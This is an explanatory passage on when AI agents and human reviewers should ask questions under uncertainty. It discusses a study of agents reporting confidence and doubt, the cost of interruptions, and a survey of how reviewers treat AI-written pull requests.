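
Reporting two figures sometimes lowered the success rate sharply. DeepSeek completed 23% of the household tasks in this test with two figures, compared with 54% with the basic single score. On a separate set of website tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev read runs that failed only with the two-figure method and found that the agent had often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then only briefly about what to do.

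Matsnev also concluded that the agents' confidence predicted failure about as well with two figures as with the single-score methods. On the ordinary shopping tasks, the final confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.83 with two figures and 0.85 with the basic single score. On the ordinary household tasks, the gap was larger, at 0.73 and 0.85.

The paper describes doubt about the request as a weak predictor of failure, but this seems to result from scoring higher doubt as a prediction of success. For GPT-5.1 on the shopping tasks with missing details, average doubt had an AUROC of 0.13, so in about 87% of pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher doubt. When higher doubt is scored as a prediction of failure instead, the AUROC averages 0.72 over the five models, about the same as the 0.70 for final confidence. These figures depend on few successes, since the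 models completed only 4% to 19% of those tasks.

The study has other limits besides forcing only the two-figure agents to ask. An agent that asked about an incomplete request always received the full original request, but real customers may be away or may not know the answer. The two-figure agents also had to ask whenever their doubt was high enough, even if they were already likely to succeed. This resembles the policy of consulting whenever someone can learn something, so combining the two figures might avoid some questions.

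### What questions cost the people who answer them

An assistant that wrongly reports a missing document wastes an employee's time. When the assistant is 70% confident, an answer that settles the matter is worth 30 and a consultation costs 10. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if more than a third of the gaps the assistant reports are real.

The cost of a question includes the interruption as well as the time it takes to answer. If an employee takes long enough to get back to other work that the cost rises to 35, even the question about B isn't worth asking. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes, so needless questions early in a shift can make later answers worse.

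Asking several questions at once can reduce the cost. Suppose that, of the cost of 10 per question, 8 comes from interrupting someone and 2 from answering. Five questions then cost 50 if asked separately and 18 if asked together. Asking them together can also make more questions worth asking. If the assistant already has to interrupt an employee about B, adding a question about C costs only 2 and is worth 5. The saving disappears if a claim's deadline passes while the assistant is collecting questions.

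### Doubts that nobody can resolve in time

Sometimes no question will help before the deadline, and people have to choose between acting despite their doubt and delaying. Programmers face this choice when they review a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI.

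The survey asked what reviewers would typically do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they couldn't verify it in time. They answered once for changes written by people and once for changes written mainly by AI.

| Response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Request specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
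| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block it until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| It varies | about 5% | about 5% |

Reviewers blocked changes more than twice as often when AI had written the code, although the question described the doubt in the same words both times. One explanation is that reviewers took "probably not wrong" to mean a higher chance of error for AI-written code. About 65% of the reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

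Another explanation is that reviewers expected to learn less by asking. To clarify difficult logic, 71% would ask a human author, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. That person may not understand the code any better than the reviewer. The share who would stop reviewing because nobody clearly owned the change rose from 15% to 29%. In written answers, some reviewers said there was no author's intention to consult, so they had to work out for themselves why the code was there.

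Blocking a change extends the deadline, which is worthwhile if someone can use the extra time to resolve the doubt and the expected benefit outweighs the harm from the delay. If nobody can explain the code, blocking it amounts to rejecting it. For a change that is 95% likely to be right, that may do more harm than the error it prevents. The reviewers' answers don't show how often they would make this mistake, because the survey didn't specify probabilities or how harmful each outcome would be.

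The survey also relied on self-reports. The question about human-written code always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged reviewers to make their answers differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Both results can be right, because reviewers of a whole pull request may need to question the author later and so have more reason to care who wrote it.

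Reviewers also chose what they would most like to receive with a change. For AI-written code, 36% wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited, compared with 12% for human-written code. A further 34% wanted a statement that someone could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16% for human-written code. About 13% wanted only a named maintenance owner in both cases.
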